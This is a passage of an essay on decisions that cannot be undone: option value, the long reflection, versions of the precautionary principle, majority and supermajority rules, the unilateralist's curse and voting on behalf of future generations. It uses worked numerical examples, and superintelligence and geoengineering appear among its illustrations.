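Making the company pay for the villagers' losses would change this. Clearing the forest now would bring an expected profit of $2 million, after average compensation of $10 million. If the company instead waited and cleared the forest only if it proved worthless, its expected profit would be $3 million. The company would then expect to gain $1 million by waiting, just as society does. But this works only if money can make up for the loss and the company can afford to pay. If the villagers might die, the company could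 again profit from acting before anyone knows the danger.

It also matters who makes the later decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a real option requires a credible right and a meaningful decision later. If the company will decide alone in ten years, the villagers don't hold an option. The delay may still help them, but only if the company then chooses to consider what the laboratory found.

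### The long reflection

Some longtermists think humanity should postpone its most lasting commitments for thousands of years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes 2018 interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. MacAskill argues that people today are probably making equally bad moral mistakes without noticing, so they should put a lot of weight on "moral option value", the value of being able to act later on a better understanding of right and wrong.

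MacAskill therefore proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then put off steps such as settling other star systems while perhaps ten billion people spent 10,000 years debating what is valuable. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is only a thousandth of one per cent of the time available. People would make the judgements, though AI systems could supply arguments. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless simply to tell such systems to work out what is right and do it.

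Toby Ord makes a similar proposal in his book *The Precipice*. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his description of a humanity that is safe from catastrophe and has time to consider which future would best realise its potential. MacAskill still favours keeping options open. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he warned that if we lock in today's best guesses about the ideal future, some errors that nobody can see yet could become permanent.

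*Long reflection*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes critics' argument that nearly eliminating the risk of extinction would itself require large irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and enhancing human minds, the same decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Enforcing the reflection could also be irreversible, because somebody would have to be able to stop anyone on Earth from launching a settlement for thousands of years, and a body with that much power might be impossible to remove.

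The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal for a long reflection "spectacularly bad". A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that humanity may never be able to coordinate such a long delay, but that the theory is sound. The commenter argues that launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 could be a catastrophe by the standards of later people, so a wise enough society would be prepared to wait for millennia. This argument supports waiting more than it supports a collective pause, because people can decline a particular commitment without first getting everyone to stop and think.

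MichaelA also quotes a different objection, from Lukas Gloor. People who think that preventing suffering matters most sometimes hear that they should help humanity survive, because wiser descendants can always decide not to spread through space if that would cause too much suffering. Gloor answers that if such careful and compassionate people are in charge, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided, so the option is useful mainly when it is least needed. He worries more about futures in which things go wrong by accident and nobody compassionate has control. He still accepts that option value counts for something, because our descendants will know more than we do.

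His point also applies to the forest. Suppose that whoever controls it next decade may clear it regardless of the test result. Waiting is worth $13 million if they heed the result and $6 million if they don't, so it is better than clearing now only if they are more than 6/7 (about 86%) likely to heed it. But distrust of later decision makers is a reason to act now only if those who would act now are more trustworthy. For example, a company's claim that its successors can't be trusted with a decision about superintelligence doesn't show that the company can be.

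### Waiting and asking

Waiting can have no option value even when the lack of consent matters a great deal. If the company knows exactly what clearing the forest will do, it has nothing to learn by waiting, but the villagers who will lose their homes still have just as strong a claim to them. Waiting can also be wise when everybody has consented, for example if all the villagers want the forest gone but the laboratory is a week from finishing its test.

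In the case of the full flight, if the traveller's agent could predict the stranger's answer with certainty, waiting for a reply would have no quasi-option value. The agent would still need the reply, because a correct prediction is not consent.

Waiting leaves time to ask. An agent that waits ten minutes before cancelling a stranger's booking can still get the stranger's answer before the flight closes, but once it has cancelled, it can only apologise. So an irreversible action that needs consent should usually wait for it, even when there is nothing else to learn. The people harmed by the delay may not have agreed to it either, including those who might die waiting for cures that a superintelligence could have found. Their loss counts against a long delay, but it does not mean that anyone else has consented. A government that put off spraying for ten years to study the clouds, but consulted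 nobody, would know much more about the weather but have no more agreement from the farmers whose rain might change.

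## What does a precautionary principle require?

The case for leaving the forest standing depended on knowing the odds that the plant would prove valuable. When nobody knows the odds, governments often turn to a precautionary principle, which requires guarding against a serious threat before anyone has proved it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to show why people want such a rule. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time scientists proved the link, many people had already breathed the fibres.

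Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, states should not put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled. A government can still comply without acting if it judges every available measure too expensive.

The Wingspread Statement is a stronger version of the precautionary principle. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up at a conference in 1998, and the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) publishes it. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires the decision process to include the people who may be affected.

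How demanding a precautionary principle is depends on what the proponents of an action have to prove. If they had to prove absolute safety, nobody could do anything new, but most defenders of the principle have a lower standard in mind. Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about the risks. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while one that may sell the product until somebody proves harm may prefer not to.

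Sunstein regards the weak version as a truism, but one worth stating. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

### Sunstein's objection

The strong version that Sunstein attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, rather than that it is too cautious.

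A precautionary principle can forbid the same precaution it requires, because the precaution may also cause harm. Years of testing protect patients from dangerous new drugs, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have helped them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and leave people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

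Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, so the side effects of a new drug worry them more than the deaths of patients who never receive it. He accepts that people may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. But that preference doesn't help them choose when either option could end in disaster.

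One reply to the contradiction is to ignore threats with too little evidence behind them. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the contradiction returns whenever there is enough evidence that the precaution itself is harmful. Others reply that a government's duty not to cause harm is stronger than its duty to do good. Steel points out that a ban is also a government action, so a harmful ban would breach the duty not to cause harm.

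A better reply is that the dangers on the two sides are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. So Sunstein's deadlock may be less common than he suggests. A decision maker still needs a way to judge which danger should count for more.

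### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, so it is attractive when they are unknown.

Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. The authorities can add iron acetate, which will harm land animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists have three theories: the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

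| Option | Iron would save the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

By maximin the authorities should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Now let *p* be the probability that the iron would save the lake and *q* the probability that the lake will die anyway. The expected values are

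add iron: −5 − 12*q*

do nothing: −12*p* − 12*q*.

Adding iron is therefore better on average if 12*p* is more than 5, that is, if *p* is above about 42%. Even if the scientists became 90% sure that the iron would work, authorities following maximin would still let the lake die, because adding iron would carry a small chance of both losing the lake and harming the animals.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on Rawls, would use maximin only when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and those results are realistic possibilities. Hopster observes that scholars seem to agree on the last condition, though they argue about nearly everything else in the precautionary principle.

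The lake case doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because doing nothing may leave the lake dead, which is hardly an acceptable minimum. But suppose the authorities could save the lake, whichever theory is right, by pumping air into the water at a cost of 1. The conditions could then hold, and maximin recommends the pumps. Sunstein's objection no longer applies, because the pumps don't risk causing a disaster themselves.

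But expected value also favours the pumps, unless the chance that the lake will recover anyway is above 11/12 (about 92%). Anyone with good evidence for such a high figure would have a reliable probability, so Gardiner's first condition would fail. This illustrates Steel's criticism that the conditions make the decision too easy. Rival rules agree when a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so the example doesn't help us choose between them when the precaution is expensive or dangerous. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in some conditions, including one in which ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same thing.

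Gardiner's rule may still be useful, because governments do fail to take cheap precautions. But someone has to judge which results are unacceptable and whose gains matter little. A comfortable official may care little about extra income from a new crop that matters a great deal to a hungry farmer.

### Consistency and proportionality

Steel treats the precautionary principle as a rule that calls for a given precaution when there is enough evidence of a serious enough harm. People applying it must specify the precaution, the amount of evidence and the severity of the harm. Steel requires these choices to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

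Sunstein's objection can be used to test whether a proposed rule is consistent, meaning that it doesn't count against the precaution it recommends. For example, a country might adopt a rule banning any power source that could possibly cause a disaster. If banning reactors means burning more coal, and coal might cause a climate disaster, the rule also counts against banning reactors, so it can't justify the ban. The country could then require stronger evidence. If it has good evidence of disaster from coal and only speculation about reactors, the revised rule restricts coal but not reactors. The country could also change the precaution, for example by replacing reactors with solar power where feasible.

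Steel chooses a rule by setting a safety target and then looking for the lowest standard of evidence that can be applied consistently. This answers Sunstein's objection better than Gardiner's conditions do, because it also covers precautions that have real downsides. But if the evidence and the possible harm are the same on both sides, no version of the principle supports either option.

Efficiency also doesn't account for who bears the burden of a precaution. Moving one village away from a dangerous factory may cost less than making the factory safe, but the villagers then bear the whole burden of protecting themselves from somebody else's risk. Similarly, if the company that creates the danger sets the safety target, the rule can be consistent without reflecting what the people living nearby would accept.

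### Does the prospect of learning justify more caution?

Quasi-option value gives people a reason to avoid irreversible steps while they are still learning. However, *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting scientists to discover more is a reason for more caution now only under certain attitudes to risk.

Gollier and colleagues model people who use a free product in two periods. The product may turn out to be toxic, causing damage in the second period in proportion to how much has built up. People learn something about the danger before choosing how much to use in the second period. Gollier and colleagues ask whether the prospect of better information should make people use less in the first period.

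The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people hold back now. They will be able to use more of the product if it proves safe and less if it doesn't, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back. But their later use will depend more on what they learn, which makes the future harder to predict. Some people respond to an uncertain future by holding back now, a tendency economists call prudence.

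If *v* is the utility people get from an amount *x* of consumption in the second period, economists measure aversion to risk by *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence by *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solve, better information justifies using less now if

*P* > 2*A*.

For a common family of utility functions, *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x*, where γ measures how averse people are to risking a given share of what they have. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

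A person with γ = 1 would be equally happy with a certain $100,000 or a coin toss that decides whether they have $50,000 or $200,000 to live on. People with γ below 1 would want more than $100,000 to give up the coin toss, and they are the only group for whom the prospect of learning always favours restraint. People with γ above 1 are more averse to risk and would accept less. For them, the prospect of learning can favour using more of the product now. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear which group a society resembles.

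Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution, because people can't remove what they have released. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information reduced first-period use from 10 units to 4 when people could later undo the build-up, and to less than 2 when they couldn't. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, so first-period use could rise or fall overall.

The result concerns only how much the prospect of learning adds to or subtracts from the caution that people who fear risk already have reason to take. Still, it undermines a popular economic argument for precaution, which Gollier and Treich's *Option Value and Precaution* says has a weak basis. The model also treats society as a single consumer. If one group uses the product and another is poisoned, the users' tolerance for risk determines how much danger the others face.

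### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would keep the principle for extreme cases, in which harm could spread through a whole system and destroy it permanently. They compare this to a gambler who loses everything and can't return to the game. If each bet carries a probability *p* of ruin, independent of the others, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* bets is

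1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each bet carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1% after a hundred bets, 63% after ten thousand and 99.3% after fifty thousand. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

That follows only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink quickly. If each bet were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at one in ten thousand, the total risk would never exceed one in five thousand. But Taleb and colleagues make the good point that anyone who defends a single bet as a special case could defend the next one the same way. Each company that builds a more powerful AI system could call its own small risk acceptable, and together the companies could make disaster likely.

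They also argue that permanent ruin is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if every option carries some chance of ruin, every option is infinitely bad, and the principle again leads to the paralysis Sunstein described. Comparing the probabilities of ruin would avoid this. However, always choosing the option with the lowest probability would require people to give up everything else they value, even to reduce the risk by one in a trillion.

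Taleb and colleagues reply in part that some risks are practically zero because life on Earth has survived countless natural variations over three billion years, while a new technology has no such record. They think ordinary risk analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage would stay local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed. Their argument about crops is much less convincing. A gene can spread across the world without ruining anything, and Sunstein notes that cheaper, healthier modified food might save many lives.

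### Can people waive precaution?

Taleb and colleagues allow individuals to "bet the farm" but hold policymakers responsible for protecting society. Consent explains much of this difference. A climber on a dangerous ridge waives her own claim to safety and gets the benefit of the climb. Someone who exposes strangers to the same danger may keep the benefit while the strangers bear the loss. The philosopher Simon Caney makes this complaint about climate change, where most of the people who profit from the risk don't bear it.

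*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Reasonable people differ in how much extra weight they give. The climber can follow her own attitude to risk, but if she gambles with other people's lives, she replaces their attitudes with hers. When she doesn't know what risks they would take, she has good reason to assume that some of them are more cautious than she is.

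People can sometimes waive a precaution that protects only them. A dying patient who understands the danger can agree to take a drug that hasn't finished its trials. This partly answers Sunstein's example of slow drug approval, since a government can keep strict rules for general sale and make an exception for informed volunteers. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer also helps, because volunteers then know more about the risks they accept.

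But if the treatment uses a live virus that could spread, the patient's agreement is no longer enough, because the people the patient meets are also at risk. For a danger to the whole world, every living person would have to waive their claim, and small children and people not yet born couldn't. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes a limit that doesn't depend on their agreement: the living should not impose conditions on future generations that they could not accept themselves.

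The Wingspread Statement requires that affected people be included in the decision, which gives them a chance to object and to point out dangers that others have missed. But they don't give up any rights by taking part. Villagers who attend a hearing about a nearby factory, for example, have not accepted its risks by attending.

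## How much should majority approval count?

If villagers vote 60 to 40 to allow a nearby factory, the forty who voted against it have not accepted its risks. The result may still give them a good reason to go along with it, depending on what justifies majority rule. Its defenders give three main reasons: it respects people as equals, it is the only rule that meets certain conditions of even-handedness, and large groups are often right.

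### Equal votes

In *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the idea that respect requires counting everyone's opinion equally when people disagree about something they have to settle together.

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, supplied the second reason. He proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

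- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it treats all voters alike.
- Neutrality: it treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts an option, and one changed vote is enough to break a tie.

A case with ten voters shows why the theorem holds. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the vote is five to five and everyone switches sides, the count is unchanged, so the result must be unchanged too. Neutrality requires the result to switch, and only a tie stays the same when switched, so five to five must be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that a sixth vote for either option breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for that option can't undo this, so the option with more votes always wins.

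A supermajority rule is not neutral, because it requires more than a simple majority for one of the options. According to the encyclopedia, this can be justified when there is a presumption in favour of one side, such as a defendant's innocence. Irreversibility is a similar reason to favour one side. If voters reject a dam, they can still approve it next year, but once it is built they can't get the valley back. Voters can be respected equally without treating those two options alike. The legal scholar Christopher Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, also thinks that disagreement alone doesn't show that a democratic government must be neutral.

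In his article, Waldron responds to Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. Dworkin thought a vote would be a terrible way to choose the victim, because friendships and grudges would decide it, and that drawing lots would be fairer. Waldron agrees, but he thinks the passengers could properly vote on which principle to follow, such as drawing lots or starting with whoever is least likely to survive anyway. By the same reasoning, countries might vote on general rules for cooling the planet, even though they should not vote on whose harvest will fail. But voting on a rule can also amount to choosing a victim, because a passenger who is already ill knows whom the second principle would drown.

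### When the losers can't recover

People who lose a vote on a bus route can hope to win the next one. The Rae–Taylor theorem shows that majority rule gives each person the best prospects if each is equally likely to favour either option and everyone has the same amount at stake. Permanent harm undermines the assumption of equal stakes. Someone who loses their home to a reservoir has more at stake than someone who gets slightly cheaper water, and winning later votes will not bring the home back.

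Suppose each supporter of a project gains 1 and each opponent loses *L*. If a share *s* of the voters support it, the gains are larger than the losses only when *s* is greater than *L*(1 − *s*), which means

*s* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A simple majority is the right threshold if each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains. If each opponent loses twice as much, the threshold should be two thirds, and if each loses nine times as much, it should be 90%. So even someone willing to add up different people's gains and losses has no reason to accept 51% approval when each opponent loses much more than each supporter gains.

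Majority rule gives minorities some protection because coalitions shift. A group that loses a vote can later ally with some of the winners and overturn the decision. That protection disappears when the decision can't be undone, and it does little for a group that loses nearly every vote. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that persistent minorities show how majority rule can work against political equality even when everyone has an equal vote. A higher threshold may not help these minorities much either. A two-thirds rule lets a minority of 40% block a decision, but a people who make up 2% of the electorate need a right that doesn't depend on how many votes they have.

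### Are majorities usually right?

The third reason for majority rule comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a dam will hold. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right and the voters make their mistakes independently. The majority in a group of three will be right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75% and in a group of 101 about 98%, and the chance approaches 100% as the group keeps growing.

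The same arithmetic can make a large group reliably wrong. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Voters may well do worse than a coin toss on a question nobody has faced before, when their experience of familiar cases misleads them.

Independence is an even bigger problem. Secret ballots stop people from copying one another's votes, but voters who never speak to each other still read the same reports and share the same assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A misleading report therefore misleads many of them together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in courts and members of many expert panels normally learn the facts only through one shared body of evidence.

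Suppose everyone voting on a dam relies on the same safety study, which has a 10% chance of being misleading. Each voter has a 70% chance of judging the dam correctly if the study is sound, and a 30% chance if it is misleading, so an average voter is right 66% of the time. The majority in a huge electorate will be wrong about 10% of the time, because it will follow the study. If voters' errors were independent, it would almost never be wrong. Millions of votes on whether a superintelligence is safe could similarly contain little more information than the few tests and arguments behind them.

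The theorem also doesn't cover questions of value. A majority may be right that a dam will hold and still have no special insight into whether the people in the valley should lose their homes for it.

### The cost of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they add up two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions others make against their wishes. These costs fall as the rule requires more agreement, and reach zero under unanimity, since nobody would willingly vote to be harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree.

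Decision costs rise steeply as the required majority nears unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100 and one voter demands too much, its supporters can turn to somebody else. If it needs all 100, every voter's consent is essential, and each can try to get the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock think that in a large group these costs might approach infinity, if we count the good bargains that people fail to make.

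They draw the two costs as curves without giving a formula, but a simple one shows how the trade-off works. Let *s* be the share of voters who must agree, *H* the size of the harm that the group could do to a person, and *D* the difficulty of bargaining. If external costs are *H*(1 − *s*) and decision costs are *D*/(1 − *s*), the total is lowest when

1 − *s* = √(*D*/*H*).

The best threshold is one half if *H* is four times *D*, two thirds if it is nine times *D*, and 90% if it is a hundred times *D*. In this example, the threshold rises slowly with the possible harm and never reaches 100%. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that a single best threshold exists only if the curve of total costs has the right shape. With other shapes, the best rule might be unanimity or leaving the matter to private choice, or several thresholds might be equally good.

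Buchanan and Tullock's analysis gives no reason to favour a simple majority. They write that 51% "would not seem to be much preferable to 49". They expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away basic rights or property, and give the example of a rezoning that needs the agreement of nearly all the neighbours. They expect people to accept lower thresholds for matters such as fire safety or mosquito control.

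The argument depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society divided into fixed groups if one group already dominates when the rules are chosen. This seriously limits its use for decisions about the whole planet, because a rich country far from the monsoon already knows roughly what it would lose if spraying weakened the rains.

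### Why an irreversible choice needs more votes

A majority decision that can be reversed doesn't bind people permanently. If 51% of voters approve a tax increase and 2% of voters later turn against it, the new majority can lower the tax again, but it couldn't undo an irreversible project approved by the same margin.

In the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union, about 52% voted to leave. Leaving was much harder to reverse than staying, which would have left people free to hold another referendum. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required 55% approval, and 55.5% voted in favour.

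Supporters of an irreversible project can keep asking until they win, but its opponents have to win every time. Suppose most people usually oppose a project, but each year there is a 20% chance that a scare or a burst of enthusiasm produces a majority for it. If those chances are independent and people vote every year, the chance that the project gets approved within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

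If support reaches two thirds in only 2% of years, a two-thirds rule reduces this chance to about 18%. Another safeguard is to require supporters to win twice. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but it must pass the change twice, with a general election in between. In the example, the chance that two independent votes both produce a majority is only 4%.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, model a vote in which people can approve an irreversible project now or postpone the decision and learn more about whether they want it. The best rule in this model is a supermajority. But a supermajority rule also makes some people less cautious in the first vote, so a project may even pass early when it would have failed under a simple majority. One likely reason is that waiting is worth less to voters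 who may later want the project but lack the votes to pass it.

### Who gains from a high threshold?

A supermajority rule makes existing arrangements harder to change, including unjust ones. For decades, ending a filibuster in the US Senate took a two-thirds vote, and southern senators used this rule to block civil rights bills, some of which had majority support. The rule protected one minority, the southern senators, at the expense of another, Black Americans.

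Blocking an action can also harm people without their consent. In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that when people would gain from acting together, failing to act is a loss that others impose on them. The political scientist Douglas Rae went further in the 1970s, arguing that when members of a community disagree about whether to act or leave things alone, some of them will get an outcome they opposed under any voting rule. If a third of the world's countries could block cuts in emissions, the people whose land floods would be harmed by a decision they opposed.

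The case for a higher threshold therefore depends on inaction being easier to reverse. If a town can build a sewage plant just as well next year, a vote to wait leaves the question open. But if the trout in its lake will soon be unable to recover without the plant, waiting is irreversible too, and a two-thirds rule for building would let 34% of voters block the plant and destroy the fishery. It then makes more sense to require the supermajority for delay, or to use a simple majority if neither choice can be undone and the harms are similar.

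Someone still has to judge which option is irreversible. People who want to act quickly will often say that time is running out, and they should have to show that it is, since otherwise any project could escape the supermajority requirement. A ban on an irreversible project should also be easier to lift than the project is to approve. If each ban expires after ten years unless a majority renews it, it does not bind later voters permanently, but they would still need a supermajority to approve the project.

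### The unilateralist's curse

Often nobody votes on an irreversible action, because several people or countries can each take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the most optimistic country decides for everyone, and its estimate of the benefits is likely to be too high.

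Suppose the project is a bad idea, and each of the 20 countries independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This chance rises with the number of countries because the outcome depends on the country most in favor of the project. Condorcet's theorem instead concerns the middle of a group's opinions, which becomes more reliable as the group grows.

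Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Giving every actor a veto creates the opposite problem, that good projects get blocked. If each of the 20 actors has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 64%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council may be mistakes of this kind, although others reflect national interests. The table compares four rules for the 20 actors, assuming each has a 5% chance of misjudging a project, whether it is good or bad.

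| Rule | A bad project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may go ahead | 64% | Almost never |
| At least 11 must agree | Less than 1 in a billion | About 1 in 90 million |
| At least 14 must agree | Almost never | About 1 in 29,000 |
| All 20 must agree | Almost never | 64% |

Both voting rules do far better than letting any single actor go ahead or giving every actor a veto, and the higher threshold adds only a small risk of blocking something good. But these figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all 20 actors rely on one climate model that has a 5% chance of misleading them all, every rule in the table fails 5% of the time. Shared errors make the curse less severe, but they also make voting much less effective at correcting it.

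### Should one actor defer to the others?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good, who could start or spoil a project alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias from the unilateralist's curse. Actors can do this by sharing information until they agree, or by each asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In their model, a project's true value and an actor's error in estimating it both have a typical size of 1. A lone actor should go ahead with any project whose estimated value is above zero. If two actors could each go ahead, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1.

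*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* says the unilateralist's curse affects only agents who ignore what they could infer from others' restraint. Few people can do that calculation well, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring in action while keeping one's own opinion. An actor could follow existing law, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something similar when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

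Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a hard case for the principle. These secret documents revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

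Ellsberg's leak was irreversible, but it gave the public information they could use to decide about the war, whereas Austin took a decision away from everyone else by releasing his rabbits. Conformity seems much more compelling for acts like Austin's, though some disclosures, such as instructions for making a weapon, also let one reckless reader act for everyone.

The principle corrects errors about what is good overall but barely addresses the claims of the people affected, and better voting would not fix this. Even if all 20 countries agree to spray, a farmer in a twenty-first has not consented. The actors who are able to take a step are also not a fair sample of opinion. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be missing from that group because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means to carry it out. For example, a vote among companies close to building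 superintelligence would leave out everyone who decided not to try.

### Voting for the next generation

A majority of the living can sometimes protect people who have no vote. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014) with the Intergenerational Goods Game. Americans recruited online played in groups of five, each group representing one generation. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Players could earn up to a dollar each from the units they took.

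In 20 games, the players chose individually. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool. That number fell to two by the third generation and zero by the fourth. Yet 68% of the players had taken a fair share of ten units or fewer. In most groups, a minority had exhausted the pool.

In another 20 games, each of the five players proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived through every generation. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse partly explains this. If five players choose separately, and each has a 68% chance of taking a fair ten units and otherwise takes 20, the pool survives only if all five take ten, which has a 15% chance. Under median voting, three are enough, which raises the chance to 81%. The share of players who chose ten units or fewer also rose, to 88%, probably because they no longer feared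 that others would make their restraint pointless.

The vote rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues ran a version in which the median vote bound three players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' real choices, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial voting, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. An agreement among most of the countries able to spray, or most of the companies building superintelligence, would have the same weakness because it wouldn't bind the rest.

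Voting worked because most players cared about the next group. A selfish player did best by proposing 20, and if three of the five had done so, the vote would have forced the other two to help exhaust the pool. Deciding together does not reliably protect later people. In the Kochi experiment, most groups without a representative for the future took the larger sum, although their members had to agree on it. Hauser and colleagues also told their players exactly how much they could take before losing the pool, and the players had to sacrifice only a few cents, which is easier than giving up a fuel or a technology. When the researchers lowered the safe total by ten units, so that players had to give up more, a pool's chance of surviving fell by about 15 percentage points.

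Approval by the living can show that they are willing to make a sacrifice. If they judge well and their errors are reasonably independent, their approval can also be evidence about facts that matter to later people, such as whether a waste store will leak. But it can't show that people not yet born accept the leak. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a unanimity rule removes external costs only for the people whose agreement it requires. If everyone alive gains from using up a resource and only later people lose, selfish voters would approve it unanimously, so raising the threshold from 51% to 100% would protect nobody. If the decision is irreversible, later generations can't undo it by voting again.

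## What happened when consent was sought for solar geoengineering?

There has never been a world vote on cooling the planet, but since 2010 scientists, companies and governments have taken or proposed several small steps towards it. Most of these attempts ended in a refusal or no decision.

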